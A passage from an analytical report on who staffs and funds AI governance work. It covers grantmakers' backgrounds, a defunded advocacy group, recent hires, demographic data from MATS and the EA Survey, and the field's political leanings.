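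Five more were close calls, with perhaps two to four years of advocacy or an ambiguous history, and he counted each as half an expert. Some of these were vacancies that Longview was still trying to fill. Another ten had about a year's worth of internships and side projects, and he counted each as 15% of an expert:

$$1 + (5 \times 0.5) + (10 \times 0.15) = 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5$$

On the other side, he found 15 people whose background was mainly in what he called academic-style research, a category in which he also put a few recent graduates. He added the other half of each close call, and half of each of three people from the group with a year's political experience who had also done substantial research:

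$$15 + (5 \times 0.5) + (3 \times 0.5) = 15 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 19$$

This gives 3.8 researchers for every advocacy expert. The second digit should not be taken seriously, because the five close calls can move the ratio a long way:

| Treatment of unclear careers | Advocacy experts | Researchers | Researchers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's weights | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Close calls wholly as advocacy experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
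| Close calls wholly as researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Clear cases only | 1 | 15 | 15 |

Researchers outnumber advocacy experts in every row, so the direction of the finding does not depend on his weights. It depends more on how he defines an advocacy expert. A diplomat who spent twenty years negotiating treaties would presumably qualify, but a government lawyer who spent twenty years interpreting regulations might not, because she never had to persuade anyone to adopt a policy. Both have the kind of government experience that employers said they wanted.

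The census also doesn't record whether people belong to the old network. An effective altruist who had lobbied for five years would count as an advocacy expert, and a political scientist who had never met an effective altruist would count as a researcher.

Green-Lowe also counted how many AI safety grantmakers at the same five funders had worked in philanthropy or charities outside effective altruism. He found six. One had spent a decade raising money for mainstream charities, three had a few years at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held jobs unrelated to grants. None of them appeared to have made grants elsewhere. Longview did employ someone who had run nuclear-security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but that person worked in a different programme at Longview. If the count is right, nearly all the field's grantmakers learned from one another how to judge grants.

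#### From backgrounds to decisions

Green-Lowe estimated that AI governance in the United States had about three researchers for every advocate, and he found a similar ratio among grantmakers. He inferred that funders were supporting people like themselves. Many funders were on friendly terms with the researchers they funded. Open Philanthropy had written in 2016 that its methods risked leaving decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views".

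The causation could easily run the other way, because a funder that has decided to pay for research will hire people who can assess research. Open Philanthropy said it had mostly paid for training people and producing basic knowledge, and much less for campaigns for particular policies, because it was so uncertain about the risks and their remedies. American tax law also discourages grants to lobbying groups, whatever the backgrounds of a funder's staff, since donations to these groups aren't deductible and many foundations can't make them.

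Friendships between grantmakers and applicants are harder to dismiss. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that its grantmakers always step aside when the applicant is a romantic partner, very probably when they share an employer or a home, and probably when they are close friends. For weaker ties, they normally disclose the connection and continue evaluating the application. The field is small enough that excluding everyone who knew the applicant would often leave nobody able to judge the application. The rule is reasonable for any one grant, but applicants who know nobody at the fund still start at a disadvantage.

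Green-Lowe's remedy was for funders to write down what they were looking for. He had spent five years overseeing competitions for homelessness grants, where applicants knew the scoring system in advance. For example, a housing project could earn up to eight points for providing the number of homes it had promised. He found nothing comparable among the AI safety funders. Open Philanthropy had published criteria, such as an applicant's record and strategic judgement, but weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund gave each application a score between −5 and 5 without specifying what earned a point.

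This is one of the few documented cases of an experienced newcomer bringing a different standard of evidence into the field, and the funders didn't adopt it. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functioning fund had formal criteria, which was untrue. Another grantmaker made a better objection, that advocates would do whatever earned points, such as holding useless meetings with junior congressional staff. Green-Lowe replied that a longer list of criteria could include the quality of the meetings, and that grantmakers could overrule the score if they explained why. His proposal would make favouritism easier to detect but wouldn't necessarily reduce it, since a funder could award ten points for familiarity with the AI safety community.

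### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe had a strong interest in concluding that the grantmakers were not well qualified. His organisation had hired lobbyists and media specialists with at least a decade each on Capitol Hill. Open Philanthropy decided against funding it in early 2025, as did Longview, and the organisation ran out of money and closed later that year.

The case appears to fit the claim that the old network blocks experienced people. In two years the organisation held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. In its letter of refusal, Open Philanthropy praised the organisation's policy work but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. Green-Lowe couldn't see how Open Philanthropy's team had reached that judgement with so little political experience.

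There are other explanations, including one from a former employee who regretted the closure. The employee wrote that the organisation had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two members of its founding team after disagreements about direction. People familiar with the funders told the employee that these failings mattered more than any general reluctance to pay for advocacy. The refusal letter also said several other advocacy groups were doing good work and there wasn't enough money for them all.

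Open Philanthropy recommended a large contribution to one of those groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which the former congressman Brad Carson co-founded. A funder that could not appreciate political experience would probably not have backed his group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also supported the Center for AI Policy more than once before declining to fund it again.

The refusals are less revealing than the funders' reliance on other people's opinions. One funder told the organisation that it had heard from third parties that the group was not worth funding. An adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted to not being a Washington insider and to having mostly deferred to people who were. Asking knowledgeable people is sensible, but it means that an applicant's chances depend partly on private conversations she can't hear or answer. One outside commenter, who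 claimed no expertise in the subject and knew little about the organisation, defended the funders' silence. He thought that funders usually have private information and strong reasons not to criticise a group publicly, and that when all the major ones have refused a prominent organisation there is usually a reason. He is probably right, but under the same conditions a mistaken reputation could spread through a small group of funders that rely on one another's judgement.

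### Replies and recent appointments

Green-Lowe sent drafts of his criticisms to all five funders a week before publication. Several people corrected factual errors, but no one answered the main charge to his satisfaction. One grant manager warned that public complaints like his would make it harder to recruit people with political experience.

The fullest defence came from someone who ran another organisation and knew Open Philanthropy's work. He argued that its relevant teams had only about ten people, each of whom had to be good at many things. Open Philanthropy had helped to create CSET, and it often talked with people at RAND and consulted others with policy experience. As an example, he described managing a large building project without an architect on his core staff, and he thought hiring one would have disrupted the organisation.

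The comparison works up to a point. A client may know what to ask an architect, but someone new to politics may not realise that a question needs asking. Green-Lowe added that many of the people funders consulted were in junior jobs, and that most of those at CSET and RAND were researchers rather than political professionals. Grantmakers could also ignore an outside adviser without consequence, but if they ignored a colleague, they would have to face her the next day.

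Open Philanthropy had begun hiring such colleagues. Green-Lowe credited it for hiring Melanie Harris, who joined in April 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Melanie Harris* page, she had worked in the US government for more than seven years, including at the White House budget office, the Department of Defense and the House Armed Services Committee. She also worked in government relations for Amazon's cloud-computing business.

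More people with outside careers arrived in 2026. Zachary Atran came in March from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, where he had worked on the bipartisan House task force on AI, according to Coefficient Giving's *Zachary Atran* page. Ed Williams joined in May after working on data-centre policy in the British civil service and as a management consultant, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ed Williams* page. Samantha Wright, who arrived in June, leads grantmaking on strategic communications, according to Coefficient Giving's *Samantha Wright* page. She had campaigned through film and other media for more than a decade and then funded climate communications at another foundation, so at least one of the field's grantmakers has previously made grants elsewhere.

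The funder also still hired from within the field. In June 2025 Ryan Fugate moved from GovAI, where he had run operations, to become chief of staff of the AI governance team, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ryan Fugate* page. Ben Goldhaber, who works on the governance of AI companies, came in April 2026 from the Future of Life Foundation and FAR.AI, two organisations in the same network. Coefficient Giving's *Ben Goldhaber* page also mentions earlier jobs at Google and financial start-ups. Both men had worked in business before entering AI safety, so they could count as either experienced professionals or insiders.

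These individual appointments don't amount to a new census, but they show how quickly Green-Lowe's ratio can change. Atran would probably meet his standard, and a sixth expert would lower the ratio from 3.8 to about 3.2 if nothing else has changed. Harris and Atran are both policy advisers, so their influence depends on whether the people who recommend grants listen to them.

In July 2026, Caleb Watney took charge of Coefficient Giving's work on American AI policy, which Luke Muehlhauser had previously run, according to its *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). This appointment did more than any other to move control over grants. Watney had worked at three policy organisations in the Washington area before co-founding the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science, technology and industry. He is neither a young researcher from an AI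 safety fellowship nor one of the political campaigners Green-Lowe wanted funders to hire.

The funder also knew Watney already. It had supported the Institute for Progress since its early days, so it had been able to watch his work for about four years, and Muehlhauser helped recruit him. That is a good way to choose a senior colleague, and it is also how a referral network operates. Watney is now hiring his own grantmakers. His contacts in Washington differ from Muehlhauser's, so even if he mostly recruits people he already knows, they may not be people the old network would have found.

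## Whether the demographic mix changed

No one has published a demographic breakdown of the field's staff for 2022 or any later year. The evidence on whether the staff became less male, less White or less wealthy therefore comes from data on nearby groups, including applicants to a fellowship, respondents to a survey of effective altruists, and members of the professions that think tanks recruit from. The figures on gender are mixed.

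### What employers publish

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives headcounts, spending and the later careers of former fellows, but doesn't break down staff or fellows by gender, race, age or nationality. GovAI piloted a mentorship programme in 2025 for women who wanted to enter the field, which suggests it thought too few were coming in but doesn't show how many there were. Its fellowships drew about 18,000 applications that year, up from 9,700 in 2024, so it could publish its applicants' gender without identifying anyone. But a table of its dozen standing researchers by race and job title would come close to identifying them.

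Some neighbouring institutions publish more demographic data. The Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research institute, breaks down its employees by personal characteristics and pay band in its fourth *Equality, diversity and inclusion annual report* (2025). New America, an American think tank, covers the gender of applicants to its fellowship in *Who Applied* (2025).

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Gender pay gap report, 2025* (2025) states that the department's mean and median gaps both rose that year. This is weak evidence about whether the demographic mix changed, because the figures cover the whole department and a pay gap can widen when more women join, if they mostly join in junior posts.

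### Applicants to MATS

The nearest thing to a direct count comes from MATS, the AI safety fellowship, which in May 2026 analysed how it had selected fellows over five cohorts (MATS, 2026). One part of that analysis, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (MATS, 2026), gives counts by gender for the four most recent cohorts, ending with summer 2026. The percentages below come from those counts. "Passed" means that an applicant met the mentors' standard, which MATS had to approximate for cohorts 7 and 8.

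| MATS cohort | Applicants of known gender | Women among them | Passed | Women among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24.4% | 47 | 29.8% |
| 8 | 845 | 27.0% | 56 | 21.4% |
| 9 | 700 | 29.3% | 68 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 1,373 | 31.3% | 107 | 28.0% |

Women's share of applicants rose by about seven points, which is more than chance would easily produce. Their share of the applicants whom mentors approved shows no trend, but the numbers are too small to rule out a modest one (two more women in cohort 7 would have added about four points). Mentors approved women at a higher rate than men in cohorts 7 and 9 and at a lower rate in cohorts 8 and 10.

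MATS replaced separate reviews by each research group with a central, partly blind review for cohort 10 and found no dramatic shift in outcomes by gender. It couldn't tell whether its own efforts or a wider change among people interested in AI safety had brought in more women.

The rise in women's share is uncertain because the table includes gender for only 54% to 62% of the completed applications in each cohort. If women became more willing to answer the gender question, their share in the table would rise even if the same people applied.

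The other problem is that MATS mostly trains technical researchers. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* (MATS, 2026) reports that about 445 people applied to cohort 10 through the policy and strategy track and about 250 through technical governance. Together they make up at most a third of applicants, and the gender counts don't separate the tracks, so women's share of policy applicants could have risen much faster than their share of all applicants, or fallen.

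The race results are even weaker. Many groups were small and many answers were missing in cohort 9, so MATS drew no firm conclusion from them.

### The EA Survey

Much more information exists about effective altruists. The EA Survey is a voluntary questionnaire for people who identify with the movement, with results going back to 2014. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents.

| EA Survey respondents | 2022 | 2024 |
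|---|---|---|
| Women | 29.3% | 26.3% |
| Men | 66.2% | 68.8% |
| White | 78.0% | 75.0% |
| Median age | 29 | 31 |

Over the two years, the respondents became older, slightly more male and slightly less White. The fall in the share of women looks less important over a longer period, because that share has moved between 26% and 30% since 2017 and was near the top of that range in 2022. The fall in the White share is better established, because it was 88.5% in 2017 and has dropped in most surveys since.

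The number of people answering the gender question fell from 3,245 to 1,916, with a 47% drop among women and a 39% drop among men. Women may have left the movement faster than men, or they may only have become less inclined to fill in the survey.

People who joined the movement recently include a higher proportion of women than people who joined long ago, which seems to contradict the overall fall. The movement may have become better at recruiting women. Or it may always have recruited them at the same rate, but they tend to leave sooner than men and the recent joiners have had less time to leave. The survey's organisers thought either could explain the data. If women leave sooner, a think tank that wants experienced people will find that effective altruists with ten years in the movement are disproportionately men, however mixed the newcomers are.

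#### Why these are not figures for AI governance staff

The survey's margins of error are only about two percentage points, but they don't account for anything besides chance. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, a methods chapter by the survey's organisers, lists larger problems: many people don't respond, some groups probably respond less than others, and there is no complete list of effective altruists to check the sample against. The organisers suspect that less engaged people are the most likely to be missing. That may make the sample more useful here, since highly engaged people are more likely to apply to a think tank.

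The greater difficulty is that few respondents work on AI governance. Government and policy was the main career strategy of 12.8% of highly engaged respondents and 7.2% of the rest. Even if the higher rate applied to all 2,078 respondents, that would be about 270 people, spread over every policy area. Some governance researchers will have chosen "research" instead, but so will people working on global health or animal welfare. Almost a quarter of all respondents were students.

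The survey therefore covers a pool from which the field recruits community hires, but not the people whose arrival is supposed to have changed the demographic mix, such as litigators or Treasury officials who have never been to an EA meeting.

Even within the pool, the gender balance depends on the job. Among men, 20.2% were pursuing research as their main strategy and 7.8% were building skills for running organisations, compared with 14% and 13% of women. Combined with the overall numbers of men and women, these rates imply that women made up about 21% of the aspiring researchers and 39% of the aspiring organisation-builders. An organisation that hires many operations and hiring staff, as GovAI did in 2025, could therefore employ a larger share of women without any change in the gender balance of its research team.

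The survey also dates from 2024, so none of these figures can reflect the hiring of 2025 and 2026. No later survey appears to be out. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, February 2026) still presented newly released results from the 2024 survey.

### Early careers in technology policy

A study of technology policy, a neighbouring field, gives some idea of how people get in and whether they stay. For *Diversity in Early-Career Tech Policy Roles*, Adebukola (2026) surveyed 30 organisations on behalf of Public Knowledge, an American nonprofit that works on copyright, telecommunications and internet law. Thirteen replied, and 17 people early in their careers took part separately. Judging by the percentages, 9 to 12 organisations answered each question, so one employer's answer could change a result by about ten percentage points.

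All 12 employers advertised jobs on their own websites, but only five had partnerships with universities that mainly serve Black, Hispanic or other minority students. Eleven asked every candidate the same interview questions, which Adebukola counted as progress since the first version of the study in 2021. Three removed identifying details from CVs. None reported checking its advertisements for unnecessary requirements, and several participants said that advertisements overemphasised elite degrees or earlier policy jobs in Washington, and that this put off qualified people.

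In a self-assessment, 6 of 10 employers thought their efforts had somewhat increased how long staff from underrepresented groups stayed. Of the 16 early-career staff who answered a question about leadership, 10 considered it somewhat diverse, 4 considered its diversity poor, and one saw strong representation. Many said that entry-level jobs had become more mixed but that White people, particularly men, still made most of the decisions. When asked what would make them more confident at work, nine chose training in policy writing and research, and none chose support specific to their identity.

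These results describe people who lobby about issues such as broadband and copyright, which are very different from catastrophic AI risk, so they can't be assumed to apply to GovAI or LawAI. But the complaint about Washington experience applies to any think tank that starts asking for it. People with 15 years in Congress or the Pentagon are those whom these institutions chose to hire and promote. A field that recruits experienced staff therefore takes on the results of other employers' past decisions, which it had no influence over. Recruiting graduates at least gives it the demographic mix of the current generation.

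The study also suggests why there is so little data. Only 6 of 10 organisations collected demographic information on early-career hires. One respondent told Adebukola, "We'd like to collect better data, but it feels risky to ask right now." The respondent's reason was the American political backlash against diversity programmes, which could also deter an AI think tank with an office in Washington. Still, 7 of 9 organisations said recent federal actions had not noticeably affected their own diversity work.

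### The professions

Whether experienced hiring makes the field more mixed depends on which profession the newcomers leave. Government and the AI industry pull in opposite directions.

For government, one available figure comes from the UK's Intellectual Property Office, a civil-service agency that handles patents and trade marks. Its *Inclusion and Diversity Annual Report 2024-25* puts women at 47.23% of staff in 2024, down slightly from 47.86% the year before. The agency is a rough proxy for the Treasury or a defence ministry, and the percentage covers all grades, whereas experienced hires usually come from the middle and top. The agency planned to keep focusing on women in leadership and specialist roles, which suggests that they were scarcer there.

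The AI industry has far fewer women. *AI's Missing Link*, a study by the European technology policy think tank interface, used data on nearly 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide and found that 22% were women. *What price do we pay if women aren't helping to build AI?*, a trade-press article in Electronic Specifier about LinkedIn's data, reports that women were 26% of people hired into American AI roles in 2025, compared with 50% in other occupations.

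Women's share of new hires in those data varied less with seniority than one might expect. Women were 20% of new heads of AI but 26% of new directors of AI, the same as for AI roles overall. Their share was lowest, at 18%, among "members of technical staff", a title that covers many of the engineers and researchers at AI companies.

### An illustrative calculation

Imagine a field with 100 staff, 29.3% of them women, as in the EA Survey of 2022. Another 400 people join and nobody leaves. This follows the most quoted estimates of the field's growth, which probably exaggerate it. If *w* is the percentage of women among the newcomers, the percentage in the enlarged field is

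$$F = \frac{100 \times 29.3 + 400 \times w}{500} = 5.86 + 0.8w$$

The table applies this to newcomers with the same share of women as the EA Survey's respondents in 2024 (26.3%), the Intellectual Property Office's staff (47.23%) or the world's AI professionals (22%).

| Whom the 400 newcomers resemble | Women among newcomers | Women among all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| EA respondents | 26.3% | 26.9% |
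| Civil servants | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| AI professionals | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| Half EA respondents, half civil servants | 36.8% | 35.3% |
| Half EA respondents, half AI professionals | 24.2% | 25.2% |
| Half EA respondents, a quarter each from the other two | 30.5% | 30.2% |

The resulting share of women ranges from 23.5% to 43.6%, so hiring experienced professionals could have raised it substantially or lowered it noticeably. In the last row, 200 of the 400 hires come from outside professions, but the share ends up less than one point from where it started because the effects of hiring civil servants and industry staff roughly cancel out.

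The same formula applies to lawyers or defence officials. If half the newcomers match the EA respondents, the field's share of women will rise only if the other half come from a profession that is more than 32.3% women. Suppose the original staff were 78% White, as in the 2022 survey, and half the newcomers match the 2024 figure of 75%. The White share will then fall only if the other half come from a profession that is less than 81% White.

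The assumptions about size and starting point matter less than the choice of profession. If the field only doubled, with half the newcomers from the EA pool and half from the civil service, women would be 33.0% of the total instead of 35.3%. If the original staff were 20% women, every figure in the last column would drop by about two points. But that lower starting point could change the direction of the trend, since a rise from 20% to 25% would make the field more mixed, while a fall from 29.3% to 25.2% would make it less so.

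#### Why hires differ from their profession

New hires are certainly not a random sample of a profession, although the table's figures are calculated as if they were. People have to hear about a job and want it before anyone can select them. The Intellectual Property Office's workforce is 47% women. If those women were half as likely as the men to apply to an AI think tank, they would make up 31% of the applicants from the office. That is about the same as women's share of MATS's latest applicants, although nobody has shown that women officials are less likely to apply.

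Think tanks also recruit from particular specialities within a profession, often at a senior level, such as officials who worked on technology or weapons policy and lawyers who know liability and administrative law. Men and women may be unevenly spread across these specialities. A one-year visiting post in another city suits people without young children or a partner tied to a job, so it may deter more women than men if women do more of the caring.

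Referrals add another filter. MATS analysed its own selection process and found that references from people at AI safety organisations predicted success better than any other type, perhaps because those referees know what the work involves. But if mostly male staff recommend people they have worked with, and those people are mostly men, an employer could draw a mostly male shortlist from a balanced profession without treating any individual applicant unfairly. Deliberate recruitment can counteract this, as GovAI's mentorship programme was presumably meant to do.

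### Age

The median age in the EA Survey rose by two years between 2022 and 2024, but this would have happened if the same people had answered both times and nobody had joined, so it isn't evidence of a wave of older recruits. There are some signs that newcomers are older too. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024. People who joined the movement recently were about 28 on average when they first got involved, compared with about 25 for the earliest members, though few 28-year-olds are mid-career officials.

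MATS's applicants may have become more qualified, and so perhaps a little older, although MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) describes a slow trend towards fewer formal credentials. In its table, the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree fell from 44% in cohort 6 to 35% in cohort 9, while the share with a doctorate or working at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. The doctoral share then fell to 8% in cohort 10, but missing answers probably explain much of that drop, because the cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, against about 100% for the others.

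The age range of governance staff at GovAI has almost certainly widened, because it took on a former Pentagon agency head while expanding its fellowships for newcomers. The average age could have risen or fallen.

### Nationality

The EA pool is less American and British than the think tanks' locations might suggest. In 2024, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain, and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries. Of the respondents living in Britain, 34.1% had come from another country, compared with 12.4% of those in the United States.

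If the field's staff resemble this, growth in Washington will make the field less international than growth in London would, even before citizenship rules for government jobs have any effect. GovAI has been growing in both cities. It accepts applications from anywhere in the world and counted visas among its staff costs for 2025, so it hires across borders.

Hiring experienced professionals does not necessarily narrow the range of nationalities. GovAI's four scholars from governments and courts in May 2024 had worked for Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada. Their former employers don't reliably indicate their citizenship, but a think tank that wants to advise several governments has a reason to recruit from several.

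### Schooling and class

Among the 1,652 EA Survey respondents who named a university, almost 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one in the top 200. Oxford was the most common, followed by Cambridge and Harvard. The organisers thought this was at least partly because the movement had put more effort into recruiting there. The results cover a single year, so they don't show whether respondents now come from a wider range of universities.

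GovAI's senior leaders have similar backgrounds. Two of the five list their degrees in its annual report, and both have Oxford doctorates. A third had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hiring lawyers may do little to change this, because many of the Legal Priorities Project's applicants came from leading law schools. Hiring from the civil service or the armed forces might do more, because these institutions also recruit people who didn't attend such universities. However, the think tanks don't appear to have published where their experienced hires studied.

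Class is the least documented demographic characteristic. The published 2024 EA Survey results include no measure of parents' occupations or family wealth. One reader asked for questions about financial security, pointing out that advice to take an unconventional job or give away a large part of one's income means something different to people without savings. The organisers agreed this would be interesting to ask about.

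Money affects who can stay in related work. Several of the early-career staff in Adebukola's study said they could not have continued in technology policy without stipends or wage support. GovAI pays its seasonal fellows, which removes part of that barrier, but the fellowship does not guarantee a job afterwards. That risk is still easier to take for someone whose parents could cover the rent.

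## Whether the range of political and moral views changed

Nobody appears to have polled the field's staff about their politics, so the evidence on their views, like that on gender and race, comes mostly from people around them. Party politics, beliefs about AI risk and preferred remedies are also separate questions, since a former Republican aide may agree with a GovAI research fellow about the risk and still prefer a different remedy.

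### Politics in the EA Survey

In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5% on the right or centre-right. The survey's organisers later published an analysis of how individual respondents' politics had changed since 2022, with counts detailed enough to calculate comparable shares for that year.

| EA Survey respondents | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
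| Left or centre-left | 76.8% | 70% |
| Centre | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Libertarian | 5.6% | 7.3% |
| Right or centre-right | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| Other | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Blau index | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The 2022 column covers the roughly 90% of respondents whom the organisers could identify, and "other" in 2024 is the share not covered by the published figures. With those caveats, effective altruists' politics became somewhat more varied, although more than two-thirds still leaned left.

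Far fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, which led to a dispute about what caused the shift. One reader noted that the centre-left's share had grown while the number of centre-left respondents had dropped by about 300. The reader suspected that many people on the left had quit the movement after its recent scandals, and doubted that many had changed their minds.

The organisers checked this by tracking people who had given the same account or email address both times. About 77% of people on the left did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre, so people on the left were hardly more likely to drop out than those in the other two groups. Of the 228 people on the left who reappeared, 61 (27%) had moved to the centre-left and only one had moved to the right of centre. This 27% is close to the organisers' figure of 28.8% for the left's overall decline.

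Changes of view therefore explain the shift better than departures do. Another reader noted that the left's share was unusually high in 2022, so part of the decline may be noise. In any case, the move from left to centre-left is small, and few of these people work on AI governance.

*Making a conservative case for alignment*, a forum post about pitching AI safety to Republican lawmakers, cites another survey of people close to AI governance. Fewer than 2% of the effective altruists and alignment researchers surveyed identified as conservative. Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, so this sample didn't consist of governance staff either.

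### Politics among staff

The most direct testimony about the field's staff comes from Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser, who knew many of them. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he wrote that most people in AI governance and policy were personally left of centre, and that their political networks leaned the same way. He gave no figures, but he was defending his employer against a charge of political bias, so he had little reason to exaggerate the imbalance.

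The recruits' careers reveal little about their political views. Most of the experienced recruits with an obvious party connection came from the Democratic side, including Richard Danzig, Brad Carson and Zachary Atran. The views of career officials are harder to infer because they serve under whichever party wins. Carson leads Public First Action, an advocacy group for AI safety and stronger oversight, with Chris Stewart, a Republican former congressman from Utah, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). The group has ties to separate election-spending committees for Republican and Democratic candidates.

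Donations are another indirect sign of political views. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that employees of Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and Redwood Research gave to the congressional campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener. Both candidates are Democrats, but they wrote the best-known AI safety laws in New York and California, so a donor might have supported them only because of those laws. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, gave to both the Republican and the Democratic committees tied to Public First. Transformer, whose main donor is Coefficient Giving, focused mainly on AI companies' employees and didn't calculate how governance researchers divide their donations.

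The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by an America First advocacy group, claims that 99.8% of the effective altruist network's political giving went to Democrats. That figure includes very large donors such as Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, so even if it is accurate, it mostly reflects donations by a few rich people, not by the researchers.

### Funding for work on the right

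Some people in the field thought that Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, was helping to keep it left-leaning. One critic claimed on a forum that Open Philanthropy would not support policy work that was "even slightly right of center". The critic had pieced this together from second-hand accounts and attributed the alleged restriction to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was active in Democratic politics. Good Ventures, the foundation Moskovitz runs with his wife, was Open Philanthropy's largest source of money.

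Muehlhauser replied in November 2024 that almost all the American work his organisation funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and neglected, and said his team regularly recommended right-of-centre projects to several funders. When a reader pointed out that he hadn't said whether Good Ventures was one of them, Muehlhauser acknowledged that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and far narrower than the critic had claimed.

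Muehlhauser also argued that the field lacked good right-of-centre proposals, not money to fund them. He said other donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but his team had found only a few strong opportunities in years of looking. The critic was unconvinced, and thought Open Philanthropy's past choices had left it poorly connected to people who could do such work. The critic also estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, particularly for his own team.

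Someone else had a language model search Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024, and it found none to right-of-centre American policy organisations. As another reader suggested, the same search might not have found any to left-of-centre ones either.

Muehlhauser's acknowledgement is good evidence that some restriction existed, but not that it was as broad as the critic believed. The shortage of proposals may well have been both real and partly caused by the funder, because a conservative who hears that the main funder won't support her is unlikely to spend months planning a think tank.

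In October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that the foundation Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Open Philanthropy didn't expect the change to make a huge difference because it already worked with other donors.

### Horizon and both parties

Horizon is the main counterexample to the broad form of the critic's claim. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, and Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's 2025 article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Fellows have also gone to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Binghamton University lists the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party among past hosts.

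Horizon's placements show that it finds people who can work for either party, but a fellow with a Republican host isn't necessarily a Republican. Horizon says that each host decides what its fellow works on, and a left-leaning engineer can explain computer chips to a Republican senator. A think tank that hired ten Horizon alumni might become much better at talking to Republicans even if all ten voted Democratic.

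An unnamed source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows held a wide range of views on effective altruism and on export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI and opposing burdensome regulation. The essays are better evidence than the source's claim because they are public and argue against views common in the network that funded the fellowship, but they don't show how many fellows agree with them.

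### New groups on the right

Conservatives became much more visible in campaigns about AI in 2025 and 2026, mostly through new organisations. The Alliance for Secure AI started in Washington in June 2025 with advertisements tailored to different political audiences, according to the *Alliance for Secure AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, is a longtime political strategist. In July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build Republican support for AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia reported in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (2026).

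A larger coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, launched in March 2026 with the Heritage Foundation, the Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project among its members. It planned to spend at least eight figures that year on lobbying and advertising, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Much of its work concerns children's safety online, so it only partly overlaps with research on catastrophic risk.

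Humans First has closer ties to the old network, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) traced them. The group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 it brought left-wing activists together with allies of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, in a New York church hall. A month later it became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021.

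One conservative publisher accused Humans First of repackaging an existing regulatory programme for the right. Kremer said the group was already independent when she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. The group's origins make the suspicion understandable, but Kremer had her own political following and said she joined mainly because of reports of chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves.

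In May, Humans First published a letter asking President Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed it, including Bannon. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steinhauser among the signatories, along with Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's older advocacy groups.

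The Bull Moose Project has a more hostile explanation for the field's new Republicans, claiming that the effective altruist network retained half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms as cover while its staff, donors and policies remained overwhelmingly Democratic. The group has an obvious interest in saying so, but the distinction it draws is useful. A lobbyist on contract can provide access to policymakers without having any say over what a think tank studies, whereas someone who runs an organisation, as Kremer does, can change its aims.

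Nearly all the conservatives in these examples work in advocacy. The examples are therefore fair evidence that the coalition around the field became more politically mixed, but they don't establish that research organisations such as GovAI or LawAI did.

### Moral outlook and beliefs about the danger

Effective altruists have some unusual moral commitments. In the 2024 survey, 25.5% of respondents were vegan and 20.3% vegetarian, which suggests that many of them give animals' interests far more weight than most people do. Former Pentagon officials are probably less often vegan or vegetarian, and probably put more weight on duties to their own country. The new conservative groups talk about families, which is another moral starting point.

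Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including the premise that AI poses such a risk at all. But he was speaking for the funder, and he didn't say how many of these people held policy research jobs or had come from government.

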